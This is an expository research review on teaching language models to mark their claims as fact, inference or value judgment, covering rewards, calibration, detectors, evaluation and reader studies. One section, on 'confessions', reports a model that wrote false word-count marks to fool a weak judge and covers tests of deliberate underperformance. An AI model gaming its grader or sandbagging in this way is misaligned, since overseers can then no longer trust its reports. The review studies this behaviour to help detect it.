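| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The last two columns show how often each model said "I don't know". A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 the models had no reason to abstain, and they never did. At 0.3, Qwen answered 10.3% of questions wrong, down from 39.3% at −0.5, but it also answered fewer right, 48.0% instead of 60.6%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

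Granite's collapse may have been a sensible response. Before this training, it got about 47% of the questions right. If it couldn't distinguish the questions it was likely to get right from the others, each answer had about a 47% chance of being correct, and abstaining on every question would be the best choice for any threshold above 47%. Similarly, a model that can't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones will do best by putting the same mark on every claim.

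Collapse can also come from the training method. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, many of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always score highest in such a group, so the model learns to abstain more, often until it abstains on every question. The answers in a group then all earn the same score, so learning stops.

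Their remedy rewards abstaining only when none of the answers in the group is right. They also begin with a stage that mainly rewards right answers. On one set of general-knowledge questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% wrongly. The same model trained with fixed rewards answered 34.9% correctly and 11.5% wrongly, and abstained on more than half of the questions.

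A developer could fix the reward for marks similarly by paying $a$ only when a claim marked as inference has no direct support. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{a + c}{1 + a + c}$$

With $c = 2$, this is 0.70 when $a$ is 0.3 and 0.74 when $a$ is 0.9, so the exact value of $a$ hardly matters. In the example with ten claims and $a = 0.9$, marking everything as inference now earns 2.39, compared with 7.02 for the best marking.

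This version needs a judge that searches the documents for every claim, not only for those marked as facts. The model could also earn $a$ by making up a claim and marking it as an inference, because the documents wouldn't support that claim either. The judge should therefore award $a$ for an inference mark only if the answer also gives the reasoning, or at least the assumption it depends on.

A model can also raise its total reward by writing more claims, since every extra inference earns something. Liu and Wang faced this problem when they rewarded models for correct claims. They subtracted 0.6 for every claim, so adding one raised the expected reward only if its chance of being right was above 60%. They also penalised answers that strayed from the question.

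Marks for value judgments need a different check, because no document can show whether a claim depends on a standard of what is good. A judge could compare them with marks written by people, but the reward would then be only as consistent as those people.

Reinforcement learning can't reward a mark that the model never writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about confidence values. Jha and colleagues found the same limit on maths problems, where Granite hardly ever said "I don't know" even when allowed to. Reinforcement learning alone left its abstention rate at zero. When they fine-tuned it on examples that included "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, and raised the penalty for abstaining from 0.25 to 0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems and got 26% wrong, compared with 54% wrong before any of this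 training. A developer should therefore fine-tune a model on marked answers before rewarding its marks.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A developer could train the model to state the probability that a claim has direct support, and have a program choose the mark by comparing that number with a threshold. The developer could then change the threshold without retraining the model. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) offers a theory of why training collapses when abstaining is one of the model's options, and proposes a fix similar to this approach.

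Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence in an answer along with the answer itself. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the stated confidence is $q$, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so overstating or understating that chance lowers its average score. The remaining term, $p^2$, is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a bad answer just to be certain that it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

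On questions like those in training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for one rewarded only for right answers. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, their calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large, so a developer would need to train on the kinds of questions users ask.

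*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after this kind of training, stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. If a model stated 90% support for half of its claims, moving the threshold from 89% to 91% would change the marks on all of those claims.

### Confidence in long answers

An answer with many claims is harder to train on than a short one, because a single score has to cover them all. Liu and Wang first tried a joint reward for correct claims and well-calibrated confidence. About 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right. As the model's claims improved, high confidence was right more often, so the model learned to be confident about everything. Similarly, a model whose training answers consist mostly of facts could learn to mark every claim as a fact.

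GRPO made this worse because it compares whole answers that contain different claims, so an answer with better claims could beat one with more honest confidence. Liu and Wang got better results by training confidence on pairs of answers that made the same claims but had different confidence scores and reasoning about them. They then trained the model to make more correct claims, but left the confidence scores out of that step so it wouldn't undo the earlier training.

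How well confidence separated right claims from wrong ones was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The joint reward reached about 0.62 on one test, and training in separate stages reached 0.667. Even at 0.667, a model would give the wrong claim the higher confidence about a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also used pairs in which the sentences were identical, but one version had correct scores and the other had random wrong scores. The same approach would suit marks. One version of the Mill Road answer would have the right marks, and the other would have the estimate of prevented crashes marked as fact. Because the two versions differ only in their marks, training can only reward the better marks.

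Liu, Caciularu and colleagues instead trained a model to match its stated confidence in each sentence to its own uncertainty, which they measured by how consistently it answered the same question when asked repeatedly. They also had the model predict how well the two matched, and gave more weight to good answers with accurate predictions. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

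Consistency isn't a good guide to the type of claim, though. A model may get 2.8 every time it divides 14 by 5, but 2.8 is still an inference.

The final stage of their method is easier to adapt. Another model rewrites the confidence scores as natural phrases, and a developer can change the style of these phrases without retraining the first model. Similarly, a model could always record marks in a fixed format, and a separate program could control how they are displayed.

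### Training a model to report its own failings

If a judge gives higher scores to confident answers, a model may learn to mark guesses as facts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this kind of problem. After answering, the model writes a second output, called a *confession*, which lists the instructions it should have followed and reports whether it did. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the answer's score, so a model that cheated can report it without being penalized.

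In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even where the count was wrong. It had learned to write such false marks because they scored well with a judge that was bad at counting and tended to accept them. In the confession, the model admitted that it had missed the counts. As training with this weak judge continued, the answers fooled the judge more often, but the model also admitted its failures more reliably, eventually nearly 100% of the time.

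In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is often the easiest way to earn the reward. If a false confession has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can confirm it more than half the time. The judge probably can, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it broke instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of those violations.

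In later tests, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly made the model more likely to admit clearly to bad behaviour that had occurred. But on a test for deliberate underperformance, clear admissions became less common. Most of these were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why.

The separate reward is the most useful part of this work for marks. A developer could score the claims for accuracy and helpfulness and the marks only for correctness, so that when the model marks a weak claim as an inference, this doesn't lower its reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which the answer is already fixed when the model learns to report its uncertainty. But the word-pair experiments suggest that a report after a long answer may be less accurate about where each claim came from, so it would be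 better to keep the marks beside the claims and separate only the rewards.

Confessions may also work best for deliberate wrongdoing, whereas a model can mark a claim wrongly without realising it. A model that deliberately wrote false word counts has evidence of this in its own reasoning. OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was mostly because they were confused and didn't realise they had done anything wrong. A model that invents an old speed limit and takes it for a memory is confused in the same way, and rewarding it for honesty won't show it whether it remembered the limit or invented it.

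### Detectors

A detector adds marks without changing the model that wrote the answer. A detector that reads only the text works on any chatbot's answers, and it can find many value judgments as well as inferences that are recognizable from their wording, such as predictions. But like a labeller that sees only the text, it can't determine whether the model read a number or worked it out.

A detector that reads the model's internal states has more information to use. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that detects uncertainty. The detector has about 25 million parameters and attaches to a finished model. As the model processes an answer, the detector reads the internal states at three of the model's layers, finds the spans of text that each carry one piece of information, and gives each span an uncertainty score from 0 to 1.

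For example, a model wrote that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. She won the physics prize in 1903. SpanUQ gave "Polish physicist" a score of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. A single score for the whole sentence would have shown that something was doubtful, but not which part.

The training data contained about 293,000 labelled pieces of text from answers to 20,000 prompts. To label each piece, the researchers had the model answer the same prompt repeatedly and measured how many of the other answers failed to support it. SpanUQ learned to predict this figure from a single answer, which is 10–20 times faster than generating the extra answers. Given one piece with high uncertainty and one with low, SpanUQ ranked them correctly 91–94% of the time, depending on the model. These scores measure how well it predicts disagreement among a model's answers,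 not whether claims are true, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would look certain.

SpanUQ doesn't identify the type of claim, but a developer could train a similar detector to do so. The pairs with and without the key passage would provide some of the labels, because the developer knows whether the model had the passage. Afendulev and colleagues found a trace of an answer's source, which gives some reason to hope that the internal states contain the necessary information. But a detector for marks would have to work on long answers that mix documents, memory and reasoning in one sentence.

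Each model also needs its own detector of this kind. A company can build one for its own models, but outsiders can't attach one to a commercial chatbot whose internal states they can't see.

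## Checking whether the marks are right

Whatever method a developer uses to add the marks, someone has to compare them with marks that people have agreed on. Suppose two labellers mark 200 claims from a model's answers, using the rulebook and the documents the model had. After settling their disagreements, they have 140 facts, 45 inferences and 15 value judgments.

A model that marked every claim as fact would match them on 70% of the claims. Kappa exposes this model at once, because chance agreement is also 70%, which makes kappa 0. A more realistic model might do this:

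| Right mark | Model wrote fact | Model wrote inference | Model wrote value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 128 | 11 | 1 | 140 |
| Inference | 19 | 24 | 2 | 45 |
| Value | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 149 | 38 | 13 | 200 |

It is right about 162 claims, or 81%, and its kappa is about 0.56. These totals hide large differences between the marks. Like citations, each mark has a *precision* (the share of its uses that are right) and a *recall* (the share of claims deserving it that got it). Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1:

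$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Mark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 128/149 = 86% | 128/140 = 91% | 0.89 |
| Inference | 24/38 = 63% | 24/45 = 53% | 0.58 |
| Value | 10/13 = 77% | 10/15 = 67% | 0.71 |

The average of the three F1 scores, called *macro F1*, is 0.73. The model that marks everything as fact gets 0.27.

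I would look first at the 19 inferences that the model marked as facts, which make up 42% of its inferences. A reader may never ask what these claims assume, whereas a fact marked as an inference only wastes a few minutes of a careful reader's time. A developer who reported only the 81% would hide these errors.

Precision also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose the same model, with the same error rates, answers questions that call for forecasts and advice, and 200 of its claims are made up of 50 facts, 100 inferences and 50 value judgments. It would mark about 95 claims as fact, and only 46 of those marks would be right. The precision of the fact mark would fall from 86% to 48%. A developer should therefore test the marks on the kinds of questions that users ask.

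Fifteen value judgments are too few to estimate recall well. If a model correctly marks 10 of 15, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85%. If it correctly marks 67 of 100, the range narrows to about 57–75%. It makes sense to collect extra value judgments for the test, as long as the tester then calculates precision using the proportions of facts, inferences and value judgments in ordinary answers.

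### Sorting other people's sentences

Researchers have run many tests of this kind on sentences that the model didn't write. CheckThat! is a yearly contest for fact-checking software, and one of its 2025 tasks was to sort sentences from news articles into subjective and objective. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, compare several methods on English sentences:

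| Method | Precision on subjective sentences | Recall on subjective sentences | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small model, after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a short prompt | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt based on the labelling rules | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| The same prompt plus six examples | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Five models voting | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

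With the short prompt, about two-thirds of the sentences that GPT-4o-mini called subjective were objective. The rules and six examples fixed much of this without any training. The winning Italian entry, described in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (Sahitaj, Li and colleagues, 2025), also relied on rules instead of training. It gave OpenAI's o3-mini the 14 labelling rules and scored 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the organisers' baseline. The best Arabic score was 0.69. Elbouanani and colleagues describe the Arabic labels as inconsistent, which may have lowered every team's score.

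People disagree about some of these sentences too. Sahitaj and colleagues looked at 20 English sentences that annotators had labeled differently. Some were sarcastic ("What could possibly go wrong?"), and others mixed a factual accusation with loaded wording, such as "bribed by a globalist billionaire".

A biomedical test comes closer to testing the distinction between fact and inference. In *From Facts to Hypotheses*, Gabryszak, Truong and colleagues (2026) had experts label 1,767 sentences from research abstracts by how firmly the writer commits to a link, for example between a drug and a disease. "Drug treats disease" is labeled a fact, "may help with" is possible, and "is being studied for" is uncommitted. Other labels mark doubtful and negated links.

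The best of eight models, GPT-OSS-20B, had an overall F1 of 65.3 out of 100 for commitment. It scored 71.3 on facts, 54.8 on uncommitted links and 37.3 on links labeled "possible". The model got credit for the commitment only if it also identified the link correctly, which lowers all these scores. The scores for rare labels are rough, since there were 832 facts but only 51 links labeled "possible" and four labeled "doubtful".

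Gabryszak and colleagues found that single words misled the models. In one case, models were asked about the relation between the drug and the gene in a sentence of the form "GENE activator DRUG may alleviate anxiety". They answered "possible", although the writer takes it as given that the drug activates the gene, and "may" applies only to the effect on anxiety. A model that made this mistake with "The 14 crashes police recorded may be due to speeding" would mark the crash count as an inference.

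*FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2026) allows a direct comparison between models and people. It labels 3,226 news sentences for whether they state a fact, whether they cite a source for it, and what type of source it is. Value judgments count as non-factual. Of the seven small models fine-tuned, Gemma 2 9B did best, with a macro F1 of 0.73. The two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.82 on the sentences they both labelled.

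Kappa and F1 are different scales, but the annotators' word counts allow a conversion. If both annotators gave a label to $I$ words, and at least one of them gave it to $U$ words, then one annotator scored against the other has an F1 of $2I/(U+I)$:

| Label | Gemma 2 9B | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Fact without a cited source | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Fact with a cited source | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Source is an official | 0.71 | 0.79 |
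| Source is an expert | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Source took part in the events | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The model recognises facts, with or without a cited source, about as well as a second human annotator does. It is worse at naming the type of source, though the annotators' figures for each of the three source types are based on fewer than 30 words.

Most of the models in these tests are small or more than a year old, and the best current ones would probably score higher. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can mark its own claims, because all three tests can be answered from the sentence alone. A model's own claims often can't be marked that way, as with the average of 2.8 crashes a year. If a model added "according to the police report" to that claim, it would get the label for a cited source in *FACTAPPEAL* even if the report didn't contain the number.

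The results carry over better to value judgments, because the wording usually shows whether a claim is one. A model that can spot a value judgment in a newspaper can presumably spot one in its own answer.

### Belief, hearsay and fact

Users make claims too. If a resident writes "I believe the limit used to be 40", the model has direct evidence that the resident believes this, but much weaker evidence that it's true.

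*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025) tested 24 models on these distinctions with a benchmark called KaBLE. One task was to confirm that the user held a belief they had just stated. GPT-4o was correct 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. An earlier version of the work, *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), reported that models handled other people's beliefs better than the user's own (80.7% against 54.4%).

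Phrasing strongly affects whether models correctly report what a speaker says they believe or doubt. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 phrasings. A question might read "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", and the right answer was always yes. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

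The models often seem to have judged whether a statement was true, which wasn't what they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of responses mainly did this. When the statement was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, averaged over four phrasings such as "I think". Telling them that they must fact-check lowered it to 37%. So these models could do the task, and a single instruction removed many of their errors on false statements. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models.

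A model that makes this mistake when marking claims would mark as fact whatever it judges to be true, much as many people in Pew's survey used "factual". A test set should therefore include false claims that a document plainly states, and true claims that no document supports. It may also help to instruct the model to judge what kind of claim each one is, not whether it is true. The model still has to check the truth at some point, though, because the resident needs to know if the old limit was really 50.

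Hearsay is a milder version of the same problem. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much one new sentence changes a model's stated probability. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower that probability. Jhang introduced such sentences with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and compared the resulting changes.

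In all 15 test setups, which included a few models twice, the new sentence moved the probability in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the movement was reliably smaller for hearsay, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, it dropped from 25.3 points to about 20. The models evidently responded to the difference in wording, but an anonymous rumour still had most of the effect of something they had learned. The study had no human answers to compare with, so we don't know how large the reduction should be.

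The discount wasn't always a simple reduction. With hearsay, gpt-6.1-sol moved in the wrong direction in 11.7% of cases, up from 9.2%. In the small OLMo-2 model, hearsay that supported a conclusion lost about two-thirds of its effect, while hearsay against a conclusion lost none. Such a model would weigh two rumours about Mill Road differently depending on which side they favoured.

### Marks that only follow the wording

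Hesitant wording is a poor guide to whether a claim is an inference. In *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026), a language model annotated 225 argumentative texts and counted two kinds of hesitancy. Human experts wrote a third of the texts, other people wrote a third, and four language models wrote the rest. *Grounded* markers tie a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of possibility, as in "some studies suggest" or "may". *Performed* hesitancy only sounds uncertain.

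| Markers per sentence | Experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |

The language models used twice as much performed hesitancy as either group of people, but slightly fewer grounded markers than the experts. They also ended 24% of their texts by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% for experts.

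I would treat the exact figures with caution. Bakhshi didn't check the annotations against human ones. The models' prompt also included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the people wrote their articles without it. Bakhshi thinks this instruction made the models show less performed hesitancy than usual, but it could as easily have made them show more.

If a model learns to mark hesitant-sounding sentences as inferences, some of its marks will reflect only the style of the sentences. Three tests can help detect this.

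In the first test, the tester rewords a claim and keeps the source. "Police recorded 14 injury crashes" might become "Fourteen crashes with injuries appear in the police records", and the model should still mark it as fact. A person should check that the new wording means the same thing. "There were 14 injury crashes" wouldn't work, because that claim is an inference.

In the second check, the tester removes the source and keeps the claim, as in the paired training examples. A model without the police report may not mention the 14 crashes at all, so the tester writes the claim into the model's answer and lets the model add the mark. The model should no longer mark the claim as fact.

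In the third, the tester asks the same question in a new session with the same documents. The mark should be the same.

| Test | Model that tracks its sources | Model that follows the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the claim, keep the source | Mark stays | Mark may change |
| Remove the source, keep the claim | Fact mark disappears | Fact mark stays |
| Ask again in a new session | Mark stays | Mark stays |

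The last row shows a weakness of the third test, which measures consistency. The test catches models that choose marks more or less at random, but a model that marks every number as a fact will pass, even when some of those marks are wrong. Developers may be tempted to rely on this test because consistency is the easiest of the three to measure.

The second test is the most informative. It works best when the tester runs each claim twice, with and without the report, and counts a success only if the model writes a fact mark with the report and not without it. If a model ignores the report, it has the same chance, $q$, of writing a fact mark both times, so its chance of success is $q(1-q)$, which is never more than 25%. A model that succeeds on 60 out of 100 pairs must be using the report for many of them.

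The model might still have learned to use fact marks whenever the prompt contains a document, whatever the document is about. To check for this, the tester can replace the police report with one of the same length about parking fines. The tester can also change 14 to 23 in the original report, as Abbas and colleagues did with years, and see whether the model still writes "14 *(fact, police report)*".

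A new session can also show whether a model marks claims more accurately because it wrote the answer. The tester removes the marks from a finished answer and gives the answer and the documents to a new session of the same model, which marks the claims again with no record of how the answer was produced. If the new marks are as accurate as the originals, having written the answer didn't help the model mark it, and a separate detector that reads the text and documents would do as well.

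### Marks in summaries and memory

Many AI *agents*, which carry out tasks over many steps or sessions, keep notes for later, and these notes can cause a new kind of marking error. Suppose an assistant tells the council that a 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year *(inference)* and saves the sentence without the mark. A month later a councillor asks again, and the assistant finds the sentence in its notes. It now has a document that explicitly states the claim, so a careless reading of the rules would let it mark the claim as fact. The rulebook should say that a model's own notes never count as direct support for the conclusions recorded in them.

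Something like this already happens with hearsay. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives the example of an agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores that Alice became an administrator on a particular date. A later step reads this and gives Alice access to files she shouldn't see. Kwon gave ten items of hedged hearsay to mem0, a widely used memory system. It stored eight, and Kwon's checking program flagged five of those for problems such as a lost hedge. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), each of four models that extracted facts for mem0 removed the hedge at least 80% of the time.

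How much this matters depends on the material. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon sorted bad memories by type of error. Of 20 from conversations built around hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. Of 29 from business emails, only two had, and most of the others were wrong or invented claims, which no mark could have corrected.

Lost qualifications are surprisingly hard to count in ordinary prose. Kwon's word lists found 94% of negations in text they weren't built on, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because people have many ways to attribute a claim to someone else. Language models have a different weakness. Of 20 real memories that a person judged misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six and Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten. In their explanations, they often pointed out that the memory kept the "core fact", which was true but irrelevant.

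It would be better if the marks survived in the first place. Kwon tested what helps in *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026). Each of 60 claims came with its source and certainty, written either as an aside in brackets or as labelled fields. For Mill Road, the two forms would look roughly like this:

> A 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year (per the model's estimate; unconfirmed)

> A 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year  
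> SOURCE: the model's estimate  
> CERTAINTY: unconfirmed

A model then had to compress eight notes, one of them the test claim, into at most 25 words or at most 12. Afterwards a reader, which was the same model without access to the original note, said whether the memory presented the claim as established, as qualified, or not at all. The qualification survived more often in the labelled form:

| Model | Labelled fields | Aside in brackets |
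|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |

Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running the test, and got almost the same difference on Haiku (15.6 points). Kwon also labelled 50 of the memories by hand, and 43 of those labels matched the model's.

The most worrying outcome is that a claim is kept but its qualification is lost. At 25 words on Haiku, this happened to 28% of the claims with asides and 11% of those with labelled fields. About half of the claims in each form were dropped entirely, which doesn't mislead readers.

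To find out why the fields helped, Kwon varied the format one feature at a time. Adding labels helped both models, by 10 and 13 points. Making the note longer with irrelevant text helped neither. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences did about as well as the fields on both models, though the study was too small to show that the two work equally well. Fields have the advantage that a simple program can check whether they are still there.

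This is a problem for marks such as *(inference)* at the end of a sentence, because bracketed asides like these did worst. They may still be the best format for a person reading an answer, but an agent should store the mark as a labelled field or, better, in a separate part of the database that the summarising model can't rewrite.

The study is limited because Kwon tested source and certainty, not the three marks, and used only two Anthropic models, both more than a year old. Squeezing eight notes into 25 words is also a harsh test, and the difference between formats was small when the models had more room. Even in the better format, Haiku lost the qualification more than half the time and Sonnet nearly half the time.

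Labelled fields did worst on claims whose sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin. A single source field isn't suited to recording both. The conflicting pages about Mill Road's old speed limit would cause the same problem. Listing each source with its version of the claim might solve this, but Kwon hasn't tested that.

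Summaries also merge claims. For example, "Mill Road's 14 crashes mean that a lower limit would prevent about one a year" combines a fact with an inference. The safest rule is for the summarising model to keep the fact and the inference separate and, where it can't, to mark the whole sentence as inference.

To test this, a developer can have an agent answer the council's question, store the answer in its notes and compress the notes a few times. The agent then answers the question again in a new session without the police report. The crash count can still be marked as fact only if the notes still name the police report as the source. The estimate of prevented crashes should still be marked as inference, however many times the agent has read it in its own notes.

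## What marks do to readers' trust, checking and reasoning

Even a correct mark may do nothing for the person who reads it. When a councillor reads the marked Mill Road answer, four things could change, and they need not change together:

| Outcome | What it would mean for the councillor |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing that the estimate of prevented crashes has an inference mark |
| Trust | Thinking better or worse of the answer |
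| Checking | Opening the police report, or asking what the estimate assumes |
| Reasoning | Spotting a wrong number, or seeing that the crash count alone can't settle what the council should do |

Researchers often measure trust because it takes only one question. But more trust is good only if the answer is right. A better measure is the share of right answers that readers accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. This *acceptance gap* is zero for readers who accept every answer or none.

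### Confidence labels and source icons

The experiment by Warren and colleagues, run in June 2025, mainly measured trust and similar impressions. Its 5,151 participants were US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Each looked at one screenshot of a conversation for at least 30 seconds. The user in the screenshot asked about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. The wrong ones recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

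There were six displays:

- no indicator
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence suggesting that sources agreed, or that the user should double-check

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The type of display explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust that remained after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.003). Trust was highest with confidence labels and lowest with percentages, but the two differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. Ratings from people who saw an indicator often didn't differ reliably from those of people who saw none.

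Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the display no longer affected their trust, and correctness explained 48.5% of the variation on the same measure.

The accuracy ratings, which people gave before they learned the truth, are more worrying. Among people who saw some form of confidence, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 out of 5 and those with low confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence shown affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so high confidence made wrong answers look more accurate too.

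The effects may be weak partly because people disagree about what "confidence" means. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed did, and several switched between meanings within one interview. Someone who reads "85%" as "already checked" has a reason to check less, while someone who reads it as a 15% risk of error has a reason to check more. If a sample includes both kinds of reader, their reactions could partly cancel out.

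Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, but participants in the experiment trusted percentages least. Percentages may still be a good choice, because a display should lower trust in doubtful answers.

The experiment probably understates the effect an indicator can have in real use, because participants saw a single static picture, with nothing to click and no decision to make. However, they had to look at it for half a minute, which is longer than many people would spend on a real answer about a house plant.

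### Highlighted facts

A study by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested something closer to a fact mark. In their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, a model tags the facts it takes from the question:

1. The prompt shows the model eight worked examples that contain tags.
2. The model repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts, meaning phrases without which nobody could answer it.
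3. The model writes its reasoning and puts matching tags around the phrases that use those facts.
4. A small program turns the tags into coloured highlights.

People tagged only the first 15 question-and-answer pairs by hand. GPT-4o used those as a guide to tag the eight examples for each set of questions. If someone asked for the yearly average of 14 crashes over five years, the highlights would fall on the facts, "14" and "five years", but not on the inference, 2.8.

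The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each. Some saw highlights and the others saw the same answers without them:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
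| Acceptance gap | 39 points | 51 points |

Highlights made readers faster and more willing to accept an answer, but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the errors readers missed show how this can happen. One answer said a kicker had scored two field goals in the last quarter of a football game. The model had highlighted both but overlooked a third. In another, the facts were correct but the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A fact mark could mislead a councillor in the same way if good support for the 14 crashes makes the estimate that follows seem reliable. An inference mark on the estimate might prevent this, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test one.

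The study's comparison is flawed because the researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer. Students without highlights were slower, so they may have run out of time more often, which would make them look better on wrong answers and worse on right ones. If timeouts were equally common on right and wrong answers and accounted for the whole difference on right answers, they would explain only about 2 points of the 17-point difference on wrong answers. They could explain more if they happened mostly on wrong answers.

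The harm is also better established than the benefit. If the reported spreads are between students and the two groups were about equal in size, the difference on wrong answers is roughly 2.6 standard errors. The difference on right answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right. If a model is right with probability $M$, and readers correctly judge a share $H_c$ of right answers and $H_i$ of wrong ones, their overall accuracy is

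$$P = M H_c + (1 - M) H_i$$

By this formula, highlights improve readers' accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, readers would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without.

But a reader who accepted every answer from that model would score 90%. Readers can therefore score higher by accepting more answers, even if they get worse at spotting errors. For the council, the number of wrong answers it acts on probably matters more. At 90% accuracy, readers would accept a wrong answer about 4.5% of the time with highlights and 2.8% without.

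### A display that is always right

Readers can become much better at separating truth from invention if the display shows them which is which. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were fluent but invented, such as a history of silk that featured a "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one text with no label, one with a notice that AI had written it, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had support, such as "5 / 5".

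| Display | Fabricated texts | True texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI notice | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The researchers set the panel to always show strong support for true texts and none for fabricated ones, so readers only had to believe it to be right. The result is a best case for this kind of display and does not show what people do when a panel is wrong. Horne and Nevo found that people rely even on mistaken warning labels, which suggests that many would follow a wrong panel too.

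The topics also weren't fully balanced. The fabricated text shown with the panel was always the one about matcha, while those shown without a label were about silk or matcha. Some of the difference may therefore come from the texts themselves.

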